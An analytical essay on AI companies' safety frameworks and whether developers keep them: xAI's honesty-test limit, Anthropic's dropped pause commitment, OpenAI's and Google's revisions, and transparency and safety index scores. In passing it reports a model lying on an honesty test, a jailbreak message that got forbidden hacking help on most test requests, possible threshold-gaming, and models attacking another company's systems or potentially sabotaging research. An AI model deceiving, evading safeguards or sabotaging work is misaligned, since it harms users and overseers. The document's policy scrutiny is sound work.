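Promises are easiest to check when they include a number. Gallagher describes a framework that xAI published in August 2025, in which the company promised not to release any model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on a public honesty test called MASK. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that had lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test.

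xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. That is a poor excuse unless the framework exempted such models. The limit was meant to reduce the risk of losing control of a model, and a coding agent that runs commands on a computer has more opportunity to cause trouble than a chatbot does. No penalty was available under SB 53, which had not yet taken effect.

xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 per cent. It may really have been more honest, but a score so close to the limit also fits with xAI having trained or selected the model to pass. A watchdog relying on the published figure cannot tell which. Nor could the Midas Project have made its original complaint if xAI had kept the 71.9 per cent to itself.

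Google's framework contains a vaguer promise to run new risk tests when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model spends longer working on a problem. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for the standard Gemini 3 Pro.

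Google published no new risk evaluation for the Deep Think update. When the Midas Project asked why, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations covered it. The spokesperson later said that Google had run extra safety tests before the launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

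The jump in the score looks material by any ordinary standard, although some of it may have come from the extra thinking time. Outsiders could not have told whether Google ran the extra tests. If it did, it may have kept its promise to evaluate the update, and the complaint is about documentation that was missing for seven days. Otherwise, users had access to an untested model.

### Scoring earlier promises

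Before SB 53, watchdogs checked whether companies had kept their promises to governments. The Midas Project (2025) built the Seoul Commitment Tracker to follow the sixteen original signatories. In February 2025, it found that most of them, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fully met their commitments. A missing framework is among the easiest breaches to detect. xAI had published a draft by then, but Gallagher writes that it consisted largely of placeholders.

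It is much harder to find out whether a company has put a published framework into practice. A comparison by the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and xAI its best status, "substantially implemented", based on their own survey answers. It listed the extent of implementation at Google DeepMind and Meta as unclear. xAI's answer is hard to reconcile with its release of a model well over the company's own honesty limit.

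In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked more systematically whether sixteen companies had kept eight commitments made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards, on subjects such as security and public reporting. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions taken directly from the text, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports, so every company controlled the evidence used to score it.

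The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent (25 of 30 points), and Apple came last with 13 per cent. The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for the leading developers.

Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, with an average score of 17 per cent. Together, the sixteen companies earned about eight of a possible 48 points on the three questions covering this commitment. Eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, earned none.

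The eleven companies that scored zero may still have protected their models. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence, and most of the commitments did not require a company to publish any. A company might reasonably keep its defences secret to avoid helping thieves, and some of the sixteen companies mostly do not develop models. A high score shows that a company did something that fits the commitment, but not that it acted because of the commitment or did the work well.

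### Breaches that leave no public trace

In almost all of these cases, the decisive evidence came from the company itself. OpenAI described the limits of its monitoring, xAI published a score above its own limit, and Google advertised the jump in performance. Watchdogs can also spot a missing document or a gap in a system card. A developer could avoid many of these complaints by publishing less, though SB 53 sets a minimum for what the largest companies must publish.

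Outsiders have much more trouble checking promises that depend on the developer's judgement. OpenAI promises that safeguards on a High model will "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and its own leaders decide what is sufficient. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the UK's AI Security Institute spent about ten hours looking for a way around the model's safeguards against misuse. It found a single message that got forbidden hacking help on about 78 per cent of test requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI's own testers found six techniques that worked on every one of their sample requests.

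OpenAI considered these results and concluded that the safeguards were sufficient, partly because it could still detect and ban people who got past them. A reader might reasonably disagree but could not show that OpenAI had broken its promise. The company based its decision on the Safeguards Report but published only a summary of it, leaving out details that might help attackers.

A developer can also avoid a promise by deciding that a model is not dangerous enough to trigger it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first framework, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities. Gallagher notes that Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. If another company gave in to that pressure, its system card would show a low rating and no missing safeguards, so a watchdog comparing the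 card with the framework would find no violation.

Models that a company uses only internally are even harder to check. OpenAI promises to publish its test results for "major deployments", so an unreleased model may have no system card. The public learned about the Hugging Face attack because the models had reached another company's systems and OpenAI disclosed it. If they had instead sabotaged a research project inside OpenAI, the Midas Project would have had nothing to compare with OpenAI's framework.

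The same problem affects the promise to halt development at the Critical level. OpenAI says it determined "soon after" the Hugging Face attack that Astra might reach that level, and that it paused work that did not meet its new safeguards. Its account of Astra's internal use gives no date for either step, so outsiders cannot tell whether development continued after OpenAI should have stopped it.

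Employees are better placed than outside watchdogs to know whether a developer is following its plan. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows any employee to request a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, with some limits for sensitive information. Employees can also report suspected violations inside the company.

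## What happens when a developer rewrites its plan in public view?

A developer that no longer wants to keep a promise in its safety framework can rewrite the framework instead of breaking the promise. SB 53 allows developers to change the frameworks it requires if they publish the new text and a justification, and companies can change their voluntary policies whenever they like. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic made the most disputed revision so far. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if the required safeguards were not ready.

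### The old promise and the new text

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, Anthropic committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. It grouped those measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 as the baseline. A model that could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon needed ASL-3, which meant stronger protection against misuse and theft.

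If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic could not provide them, the company would first try temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those failed, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a weaker one, or delete the weights if it could not keep them secure. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place.

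The promise was weaker than it looked. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate. The promise to stop also depended on a standard that Anthropic could still define for itself, because it had not yet written the ASL-4 safeguards that it expected more dangerous models to need.

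Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons. But it only recommends that developers of more dangerous models make a strong argument that they have contained the risk, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

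Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one, in two situations:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that it has contained the risk. Anthropic would then delay until it matched them.

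Neither situation applies in a close race against a careless competitor, when the temptation to skip safeguards would be greatest. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either one exists.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A model crosses a danger threshold before the safeguards are ready | Temporary measures or withdrawal, and a pause in training models at least as capable | No general duty to stop |
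| A rival goes ahead without safeguards | Anthropic may lower its requirements, but must acknowledge the risk and press for regulation | Anthropic may proceed, but must explain any reliance on rivals' behaviour in a public report |
| A model needs protection from theft by governments | Required or expected at the later thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| A model can do an entry-level AI researcher's job | Anthropic must argue in writing that the risk is acceptable | Threshold removed |

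In place of the pause commitment, Anthropic promised two kinds of publication. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals that the company calls public but not "hard commitments". A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from the company's models, including some used only internally, and explains whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic must get outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and is redacted so heavily that readers cannot judge its conclusions. That decision rests with Anthropic's leaders, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that the company consults on policy changes.

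The removal of the researcher threshold deserves more attention than it got. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to show that it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 has a new category for sabotage by AI models, but Anthropic now only has to describe the risk and give its reasons for accepting it.

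### Competition and the pressure to say no

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave competition as the reason. He told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", as Gallagher reports. He also told the magazine, in a remark Futurism quoted, that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". The policy's own argument is that if a careful developer stops, careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research.

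Competition doesn't fully explain the timing. The old footnote already allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a reckless rival got ahead, and Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared had not yet happened. By deleting the commitment early, the company avoided having to invoke the footnote and admit publicly that its own models were part of a serious danger.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a more convincing reason for it, which was the pressure to find that no model was dangerous enough to force a stop. That pressure matters most when test results are unclear, and they often were. Anthropic (2026) explained when it announced the new policy that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous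 results, and more powerful models exist by the time such trials finish.

In May 2025, it was practical for Anthropic to be cautious and apply ASL-3 safeguards to a model without being sure that it needed them. The same caution at the next level might have required a pause of years. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that the strongest level of protection for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

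Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy. That option would have been worse for outsiders, because the pause commitment would have stayed in the document and they would have seen no breach of it.

### Is an honest retreat better than an empty promise?

The press mostly presented the change as a broken promise. Futurism reported that Anthropic had dropped its "core safety commitment" and suggested that it might be following OpenAI, which began with idealistic principles and then took billions of dollars from Microsoft. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, said that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" to show that it was open for business. Her longer-standing complaint was that the policy had always focused on future catastrophes at the expense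 of the harm chatbots already do.

Gallagher's objection is about incentives. She quotes a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not keep funding a company whose safety promises reduced its returns, however sincere its founders were. The outcome matched their prediction, but Kaplan's and Karnofsky's explanations do not show that investors asked for the change.

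The most careful defence is *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by the researchers Williams and Freund for the policy group GovAI. They say their first reaction was rather negative, but they warmed to the revision after studying it. They think Anthropic had three choices. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have let others overtake it. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have rewarded it for arguing that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its models. They prefer the last because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment a company won't follow.

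Williams and Freund also say that releasing a model without the promised safeguards would once have drawn heavy public criticism and perhaps action from regulators, whereas a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits a high risk and defends the release will draw much less. They add that a pause under the old plan would have been a credible warning because it would have cost Anthropic money. They worry less about these losses than other critics do, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

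The defence is persuasive for the distant safety levels, which Anthropic had not defined and probably could not reach alone. It is weaker as a general rule, because an uncertain promise can still make a company work harder. A company that might have to withdraw a product has a strong reason to finish its safeguards on time. Anthropic itself says the old policy motivated it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons.

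The only penalty Anthropic faces for missing a Roadmap goal is embarrassment. Karnofsky expects that to be enough, because staff will not want to miss a public goal that their leaders support. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of the goals: launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. These steps are useful but fairly easy, so they provide little evidence about whether a public goal would delay a profitable model.

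### The promises that California can enforce

The pause commitment was never in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, the document that California enforces. Gallagher calls the framework significantly thinner than the voluntary policy and says it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them.

The compliance framework covers more subjects than the voluntary policy, though the voluntary policy makes more specific promises about some of them. According to Anthropic, the framework covers cyberattacks, biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage, and loss of control. Version 3.0 of the voluntary policy no longer includes radiological and nuclear weapons among its thresholds and doesn't mention cyberattacks as a separate danger.

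When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it said SB 53 would keep developers from "quietly" abandoning their commitments as competition intensified. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after the law took effect. This did not quite contradict its earlier statement, which was about transparency practices, because it announced the rewrite openly, but SB 53 had not made the pause commitment any harder to drop.

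A company can earn a good reputation with a voluntary safety policy while accepting legal liability only for a separate compliance framework. Anthropic's voluntary policy still contained the pause commitment when it ranked first in SaferAI's study, and Anthropic could then weaken that policy without changing the framework over which California could sue. Gallagher expects that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the compliance framework, because the company designed it to be easy to follow.

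Extending the law to every public promise might not solve this. If SB 53 had covered such promises, Anthropic might have withdrawn the pause commitment before the law took effect, to avoid liability. To ensure that a particular safeguard survives a revision, a legislature would have to require it directly.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* to say that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the other developer's.

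These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's old footnote in that they set a minimum, but the minimum depends on the rival. Once a careless company has released a dangerous model, criminals can use it, so OpenAI could argue truthfully that weakening its own safeguards adds little danger. Every other developer with a similar clause could argue the same, and all of them could end up only slightly safer than the most careless company. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry in this way.

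In the same revision, OpenAI stopped specifically testing how persuasive its models were, although recent ones had already reached "medium" risk in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). It also added categories for models that might copy themselves or hide their abilities, so the revision did not only weaken the plan. Fortune (2025) covered complaints about both the rival clause and the end of compulsory testing for disinformation.

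By summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pause commitments. They called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports. But the changes differed considerably. Anthropic removed its general promise to pause, while OpenAI's 2025 revision kept its promise to halt development at the Critical level. The reviewers' agreement is better evidence of a general direction than of how far each company moved.

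### How to tell a retreat from a correction

Some revisions that look like retreats are sensible, such as when a test turns out to measure the wrong thing or a safeguard costs a great deal and protects nobody. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had become weaker or less specific over time without clear justification. They argue that outsiders cannot easily tell honest adaptation from weakening unless the company publishes a change log with its reasons.

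Anthropic keeps a change log, though some entries are much more useful than others. In version 2.2, the company stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with regular access to the model's weights. The timing was convenient, because Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time later that month. But the entry describes the old and new rules and explains that few employees could steal a model, and that large numbers of people were more likely to get unguarded access by tricking the model than through theft. Critics can therefore dispute that reasoning without having to discover the change first.

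In the change log for Anthropic's safety policy, the entry for version 3.0, the biggest revision, has two sentences, which call it a comprehensive rewrite and link to the announcement. The announcement discusses the old policy's problems at length but never mentions a pause. Anthropic's website offers marked-up comparisons for several smaller revisions, but not for this one. A reader who relied on the log and the announcement would have learned that Anthropic had separated its own plans from its advice to the industry, but could easily have missed that it no longer promised to pause.

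Kaplan and Karnofsky were much more direct on the day of the release, so Anthropic was not hiding the change. Still, journalists and outside researchers provided much of the explanation. Williams and Freund compared the versions in detail and noticed, for instance, that Anthropic had not explained why it removed radiological and nuclear risks.

### Did the criticism change anything?

On 2 April 2026, five weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic published version 3.1 of the policy in response to points readers had raised. It clarified that Anthropic was free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate, but it did not restore the commitment to pause. Anthropic said that it had always had this freedom and that the clarification did not significantly change the policy. This was correct, since any company is free to stop developing its own product.

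In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic says that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, even outside the two situations in which it has promised to delay. This is a statement of attitude, so nobody could show that Anthropic had violated it.

Later changes to oversight were more substantial. Since version 3.2, in late April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Williams and Freund had complained in March that the company was largely evaluating itself, so criticism may have contributed, though Anthropic did not say so. Version 3.4, in July, both strengthened and weakened oversight. Anthropic must now disclose in general terms when it has redacted a public report, but it has to show the full text to only 200 employees instead of all staff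 with regular clearance. Employees who see the full text are an important check because they can object if the public version leaves out too much.

OpenAI dropped its specific tests for persuasion in 2025 despite criticism, then included harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. The EU's Code of Practice covers harmful manipulation, so OpenAI probably returned to the subject because of the law rather than the bad publicity.

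Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also links OpenAI's rewriting of the *Preparedness Framework* to an actual accident, the Hugging Face attack. Press coverage alone did not make a company restore a dropped promise in any of these cases.

### Does scrutiny discourage strong promises?

Karnofsky objects to the view that any loosening of a safety policy is dishonourable, and says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had shared that view. He argues that critics who punish every retreat teach companies to promise only what they are certain to deliver. He would prefer critics to judge each change on its merits.

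The criticism is somewhat unfairly distributed. Anthropic attracted hostile headlines for dropping a promise that several competitors had never made. Mistral, which has published no framework, could not be criticized for weakening one. Raters partly correct for this by giving low marks to companies that promise little, but a low mark for a missing document is less newsworthy than a broken pledge.

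A pattern in SaferAI's scores may also support Karnofsky. Stelling and colleagues found that companies outside the five leading developers had the highest score on 24 of the 65 criteria. These companies may face less pressure to carry out what they write, which would make it easier for them to make ambitious promises. But the leading developers may instead have been slower to adopt good practices from other industries, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

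Anthropic's two documents are a closer comparison because the same company wrote both and maintained them at the same time. Anthropic put more of its specific promises in the document it could change freely than in the one that carried penalties. SB 53 requires only a description of the company's approach, so Anthropic had little reason to add more. Even so, the contrast suggests that fear of being held to a promise affects how much a company promises.

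Scrutiny was probably not the main reason for the February rewrite. Anthropic was trying to avoid a pause, which it would have faced only if it meant to keep its promise to pause. Without outside attention, it could have left the promise in place and ignored it when the time came. Critics made breaking the promise more embarrassing, which gave the company a reason to either prepare for a pause or withdraw the promise, and it chose to withdraw it.

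## Do AI developers change their conduct after bad grades and bad press?

Press coverage alone did not get developers to restore any of the promises they dropped in 2025 and 2026, but a few disputes over wording may not be a fair test of outside pressure. Two groups have graded many of the same companies more than once, so their results can show whether companies do better after a bad grade. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and the Future of Life Institute runs the AI Safety Index.

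### Stanford's transparency scores rose, then fell

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much a company tells the public about its main AI model. A company gets one point for each of 100 criteria it meets, such as revealing where its training data came from, which risk tests it ran before release and how many people use its products. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025.

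The researchers changed their method for both later editions, and each change probably pushed the average in the direction it moved. These averages are therefore weak evidence that companies responded to their bad first grades and then lost interest.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) used the same criteria as the first edition, but the researchers asked companies to submit the information instead of searching public documents themselves. Fourteen of the 19 companies they contacted agreed. On average, a company disclosed new information on 16.6 criteria, which raised its score by about 14 points. Without it, the average score would have been about 44.

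Companies did disclose new information. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, revealed for example that building its model had caused emissions equivalent to 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide. But companies may have disclosed more because researchers asked them directly, not because the 2023 scores had embarrassed them.

A comparison of the 14 companies suggests that the earlier scores did little to shame companies into opening up. The eight that had already been scored in 2023 averaged only about one point more than the six newcomers, a smaller gap than shaming should have produced. The comparison is imperfect, because companies that release their models' weights tend to score higher, and three of the six newcomers had done so, compared with three of the eight returning companies. The newcomers could also have read the 2023 criteria and prepared for them.

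Six companies appear in all three editions.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average | 36 | 54 | 43 |

The lowest scorers improved most in 2024. Amazon gained 29 points and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 50, while Meta and OpenAI gained 6 and 1. Low scorers had more easy points left to gain, so they would probably have improved most even if they had felt no pressure. A company with a bad score could also decline to take part, as Inflection, the only other company far below the average in 2023, did in 2024.

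*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) then changed most of the criteria. Nine stayed the same and 55 were new. Some of the revised criteria were stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by loosely describing what its model could do, but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

The sample also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney joined the index and averaged less than 22 points. The average score of the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by about 6 points, from 55 to 49, compared with 17 points for the index as a whole.

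Companies also co-operated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent. One company said its team was too busy. The researchers scored six companies anyway, using public documents. These included Anthropic and Mistral, which had both submitted reports the year before.

Companies that left their reports to the researchers scored about half as much as those that wrote their own. Some of that gap reflects effort, since a company can disclose things in its own report that outsiders couldn't find. But the companies that didn't write reports also did worse on six criteria that depended entirely on public material, so they were probably less open.

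Part of the decline was therefore real, as the companies' answers show. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much data it had used to train its model, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Neither company disclosed this information in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, though it had published one for Llama 2. Some companies used their answers to explain why they were withholding information. Anthropic gave the same sentence about proprietary information for 27 of the 100 criteria.

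IBM's and Writer's scores rose instead. IBM went from 64 to 95, the highest score in the index's history, and even disclosed that its model had cost about $10 million to build. Both companies sell mainly to other businesses, which may want to know what is in a model before they build a product on it. Bommasani and colleagues report that some developers took part in the 2024 edition because customers had asked about transparency. Customer pressure may work well where customers read such documents, but most chatbot users do not.

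Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company prioritises it, and much less on industry-wide incentives. If that is right, a published score has little effect on a company that does not already care about transparency.

The December 2025 edition of Stanford's series was still the latest in July 2026. A month later, *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine developers on different criteria, which focused on what they disclose after a model is in use. They averaged 44 per cent of the available points, with OpenAI highest at 62 per cent and Meta lowest at 22. These scores cannot be used to extend Stanford's series, because OpenAI ranked near the bottom of Stanford's long-running group of developers but first in *Silent Updates*.

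### Seven companies over one year

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers grade safety practices as well as disclosure, so their index should be a better guide to conduct. The institute graded seven companies in July 2025, and all seven appear again in the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions. The table gives the companies' overall scores, on a scale where a C is worth 2.0, and the letter grades for their safety frameworks.

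| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change over the year | Framework grade, summer 2025 to summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | +0.02 | C to B- |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | +0.18 | C to C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | +0.25 | D+ to C |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.58 | D+ to D |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.26 | D+ to C- |
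| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | +0.26 | F to D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | +0.10 | F to F |
| Average | 1.40 | 1.64 | 1.47 | +0.07 | |

Six of the seven companies improved over the year, but this may not be strong evidence that grading works. A simple calculation called a sign test gives the probability of getting the same result by luck alone.

If no company really changed, and each score was as likely to rise as to fall, the seven scores could move in 128 (2⁷) equally likely combinations. All seven scores rise in one of these combinations, and exactly six rise in another seven. The chance of six or more rises is therefore 8 in 128, or about 6 per cent. Researchers commonly want a figure below 5 per cent before they rule out luck. If six or more falls would have been just as striking, the relevant chance doubles to 12.5 per cent.

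With so few companies, even a change in the same direction by nearly all of them proves little. The test also ignores the size of each change, so Anthropic's gain of 0.02 counts as much as Meta's 0.26.

The sign test also treats the seven scores as independent, which is a more serious problem. Many of the same reviewers grade every company, so if they become slightly more generous, all the scores are likely to rise together. Stanford's index shows how scores can move together. The scores of all six of its long-running companies rose in 2024, when the researchers changed how they collected information, and fell in 2025, when the researchers changed the criteria.

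The result also depends on the starting date. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), most of the seven companies had improved by December. Between then and July 2026, six fell and only Meta rose. A sign test on those seven months would give the same 6 per cent, but as evidence that companies were getting worse.

The institute made several changes that could have affected the scores. Two of the six reviewers from summer 2025 had left by summer 2026, and three new ones had joined. The 2026 edition added indicators on serious incidents and military work, which gave reviewers new reasons to mark companies down. The institute had also begun giving reviewers background on Chinese regulation, which may help explain why DeepSeek's and Z.ai's scores jumped in the winter edition. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled and then halved, although the company had no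 safety framework in any of the three editions.

xAI's fall is too large to dismiss so easily. Its grade for information sharing dropped from a C+ to a D over the year, which took about a fifth of a point off its overall score. That grade had already slipped to a C by the winter, while xAI was still answering the institute's survey, so its later refusal to answer can explain only part of the drop. A year of poor grades evidently did not stop the company from getting worse.

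### Better frameworks or approaching deadlines?

Grades for safety frameworks rose more than the overall scores. Five of the seven companies improved, and the average letter grade rose from about 1.1 to 1.5 on the institute's scale. If companies had rewritten their plans in response to bad grades, the improvement should appear in these grades.

But the EU's legal duties began and SB 53 took effect during the same year. Reviewers would give a developer the same credit for adding a section on internal use whether it did so to comply with SB 53 or in response to their criticism, so the grades cannot show which one caused the change.

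The index's risk-assessment grades, which cover the tests a company has run rather than its promises, offer a small clue. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all improved between the two summers, and Anthropic stayed at C+. SB 53 probably covers all five, and it requires covered companies to publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. Z.ai and DeepSeek, which the law is less likely to cover, stayed at F.

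All seven companies had received public grades, so this pattern is more consistent with the law's influence than with reputational pressure. This is weak evidence, because the comparison group has only two companies, both Chinese, and American press coverage may matter less to them.

A more detailed framework can also earn a better grade even if it drops the developer's most demanding promise. Anthropic's framework grade rose from a C+ to a B- in the same edition in which reviewers criticised the company for dropping its pause commitment.

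### What companies did after specific criticism

Responses to specific complaints are easier to trace than changes in an average. In July 2025 the institute listed improvements that each company could make fairly easily, and its summer 2026 edition shows which ones the companies made.

OpenAI was the only company in the index that had published its full whistleblowing policy by July 2025. The institute says OpenAI did so only after journalists revealed terms that stopped people from criticising the company. This is one of the better examples of bad press producing a result, because the policy followed reports on the same subject.

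The Future of Life Institute then told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish their policies, as OpenAI had. *Call on AI companies*, a campaign making the same demand, cited the institute's index. By June 2026 only Anthropic of the four had done so, according to the institute. Google DeepMind and Meta had made partial disclosures, by sharing details in the survey or publishing related material such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline.

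Anthropic may have been responding to the index or the campaign, but SB 53 is another plausible reason. The law has required large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel since January 2026, so Anthropic would have had to write down much of this anyway. The other three did not publish a full policy under the same law, which suggests Anthropic's own preferences mattered too.

OpenAI, Zhipu AI and xAI answered the institute's survey in summer 2025. Five of eight companies answered for the winter edition (Fortune, 2025), and five of nine did so in summer 2026. In the institute's press release for the winter edition, *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, Cumming (2025) welcomed five companies' participation "for the first time", although three had already answered that summer.

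Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did not answer the summer 2025 survey but did answer the one in 2026. They may have wanted better grades, since answering counts in a company's favour. They may also have found it easier to reply, because companies had less than three weeks in 2025, whereas in 2026 the institute sent the survey more than six weeks before it finished collecting evidence. Far fewer companies agreed to submit reports to Stanford in 2025 than in 2024, so the industry was not becoming more co-operative in general.

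**Late frameworks.** On 17 July 2025 the institute advised xAI to bring its draft framework up to the standard of Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and xAI published a full framework in August. xAI was probably working on it before the advice came out, because a company would struggle to write and approve such a document in a month. It also had other reasons to publish. It had promised a framework at the Seoul summit more than a year earlier, the Midas Project had already criticised the delay, and the EU's duties began that August.

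The institute gave similar advice to Zhipu AI, which had also promised a framework in Seoul, and to DeepSeek. Neither had published one by June 2026. They had received the same kind of public criticism as xAI but faced less legal pressure from California and Europe.

The evidence that scrutiny speeds up late model reports is thinner. In February 2026 Google published a risk report with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a week after it had updated Deep Think without one. The Midas Project's questions may have led Google to publish the report sooner, but a new model normally comes with one, and Google had presumably already planned the release.

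**Protection against theft.** Wang and colleagues found that 11 of 16 companies published nothing adequate about how they protected their models' weights. In Stanford's 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections, and Wan and colleagues say some did so because of the index. The two lists of companies differ, but this is fairly direct evidence that a rater obtained information by asking for it, though not that any company's weights became harder to steal.

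On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, to its board. This came seven weeks after news of the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site that grades the company, suggests the appointment was a public-relations move.

The same site gives a better explanation for the timing. In October 2025 OpenAI signed an agreement with California's attorney general that required the foundation to add a director who did not also sit on the company's board. The foundation appointed Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. Bad press may have influenced the choice of a safety expert, but the agreement required the foundation to appoint somebody.

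### Publishing more or working more safely

Most of these responses changed what companies disclosed. Disclosure can still be useful, because employees can learn from a published whistleblowing policy where to report concerns, and outsiders can notice if the company breaks it. But a company can improve its policy without improving its conduct. The institute's reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their whistleblowing policies. Meta's written policy was reasonable, but the company was enforcing an agreement that barred a critic from disparaging it.

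Research on other ratings also shows that public criticism can change practice. Bommasani and colleagues describe a study by Raji and Buolamwini (2019) that, unlike the AI safety indexes, has a comparison group. An earlier audit had found that facial-analysis systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii worked much worse for some demographic groups than for others. About a year later, the researchers retested those three systems and, for comparison, tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

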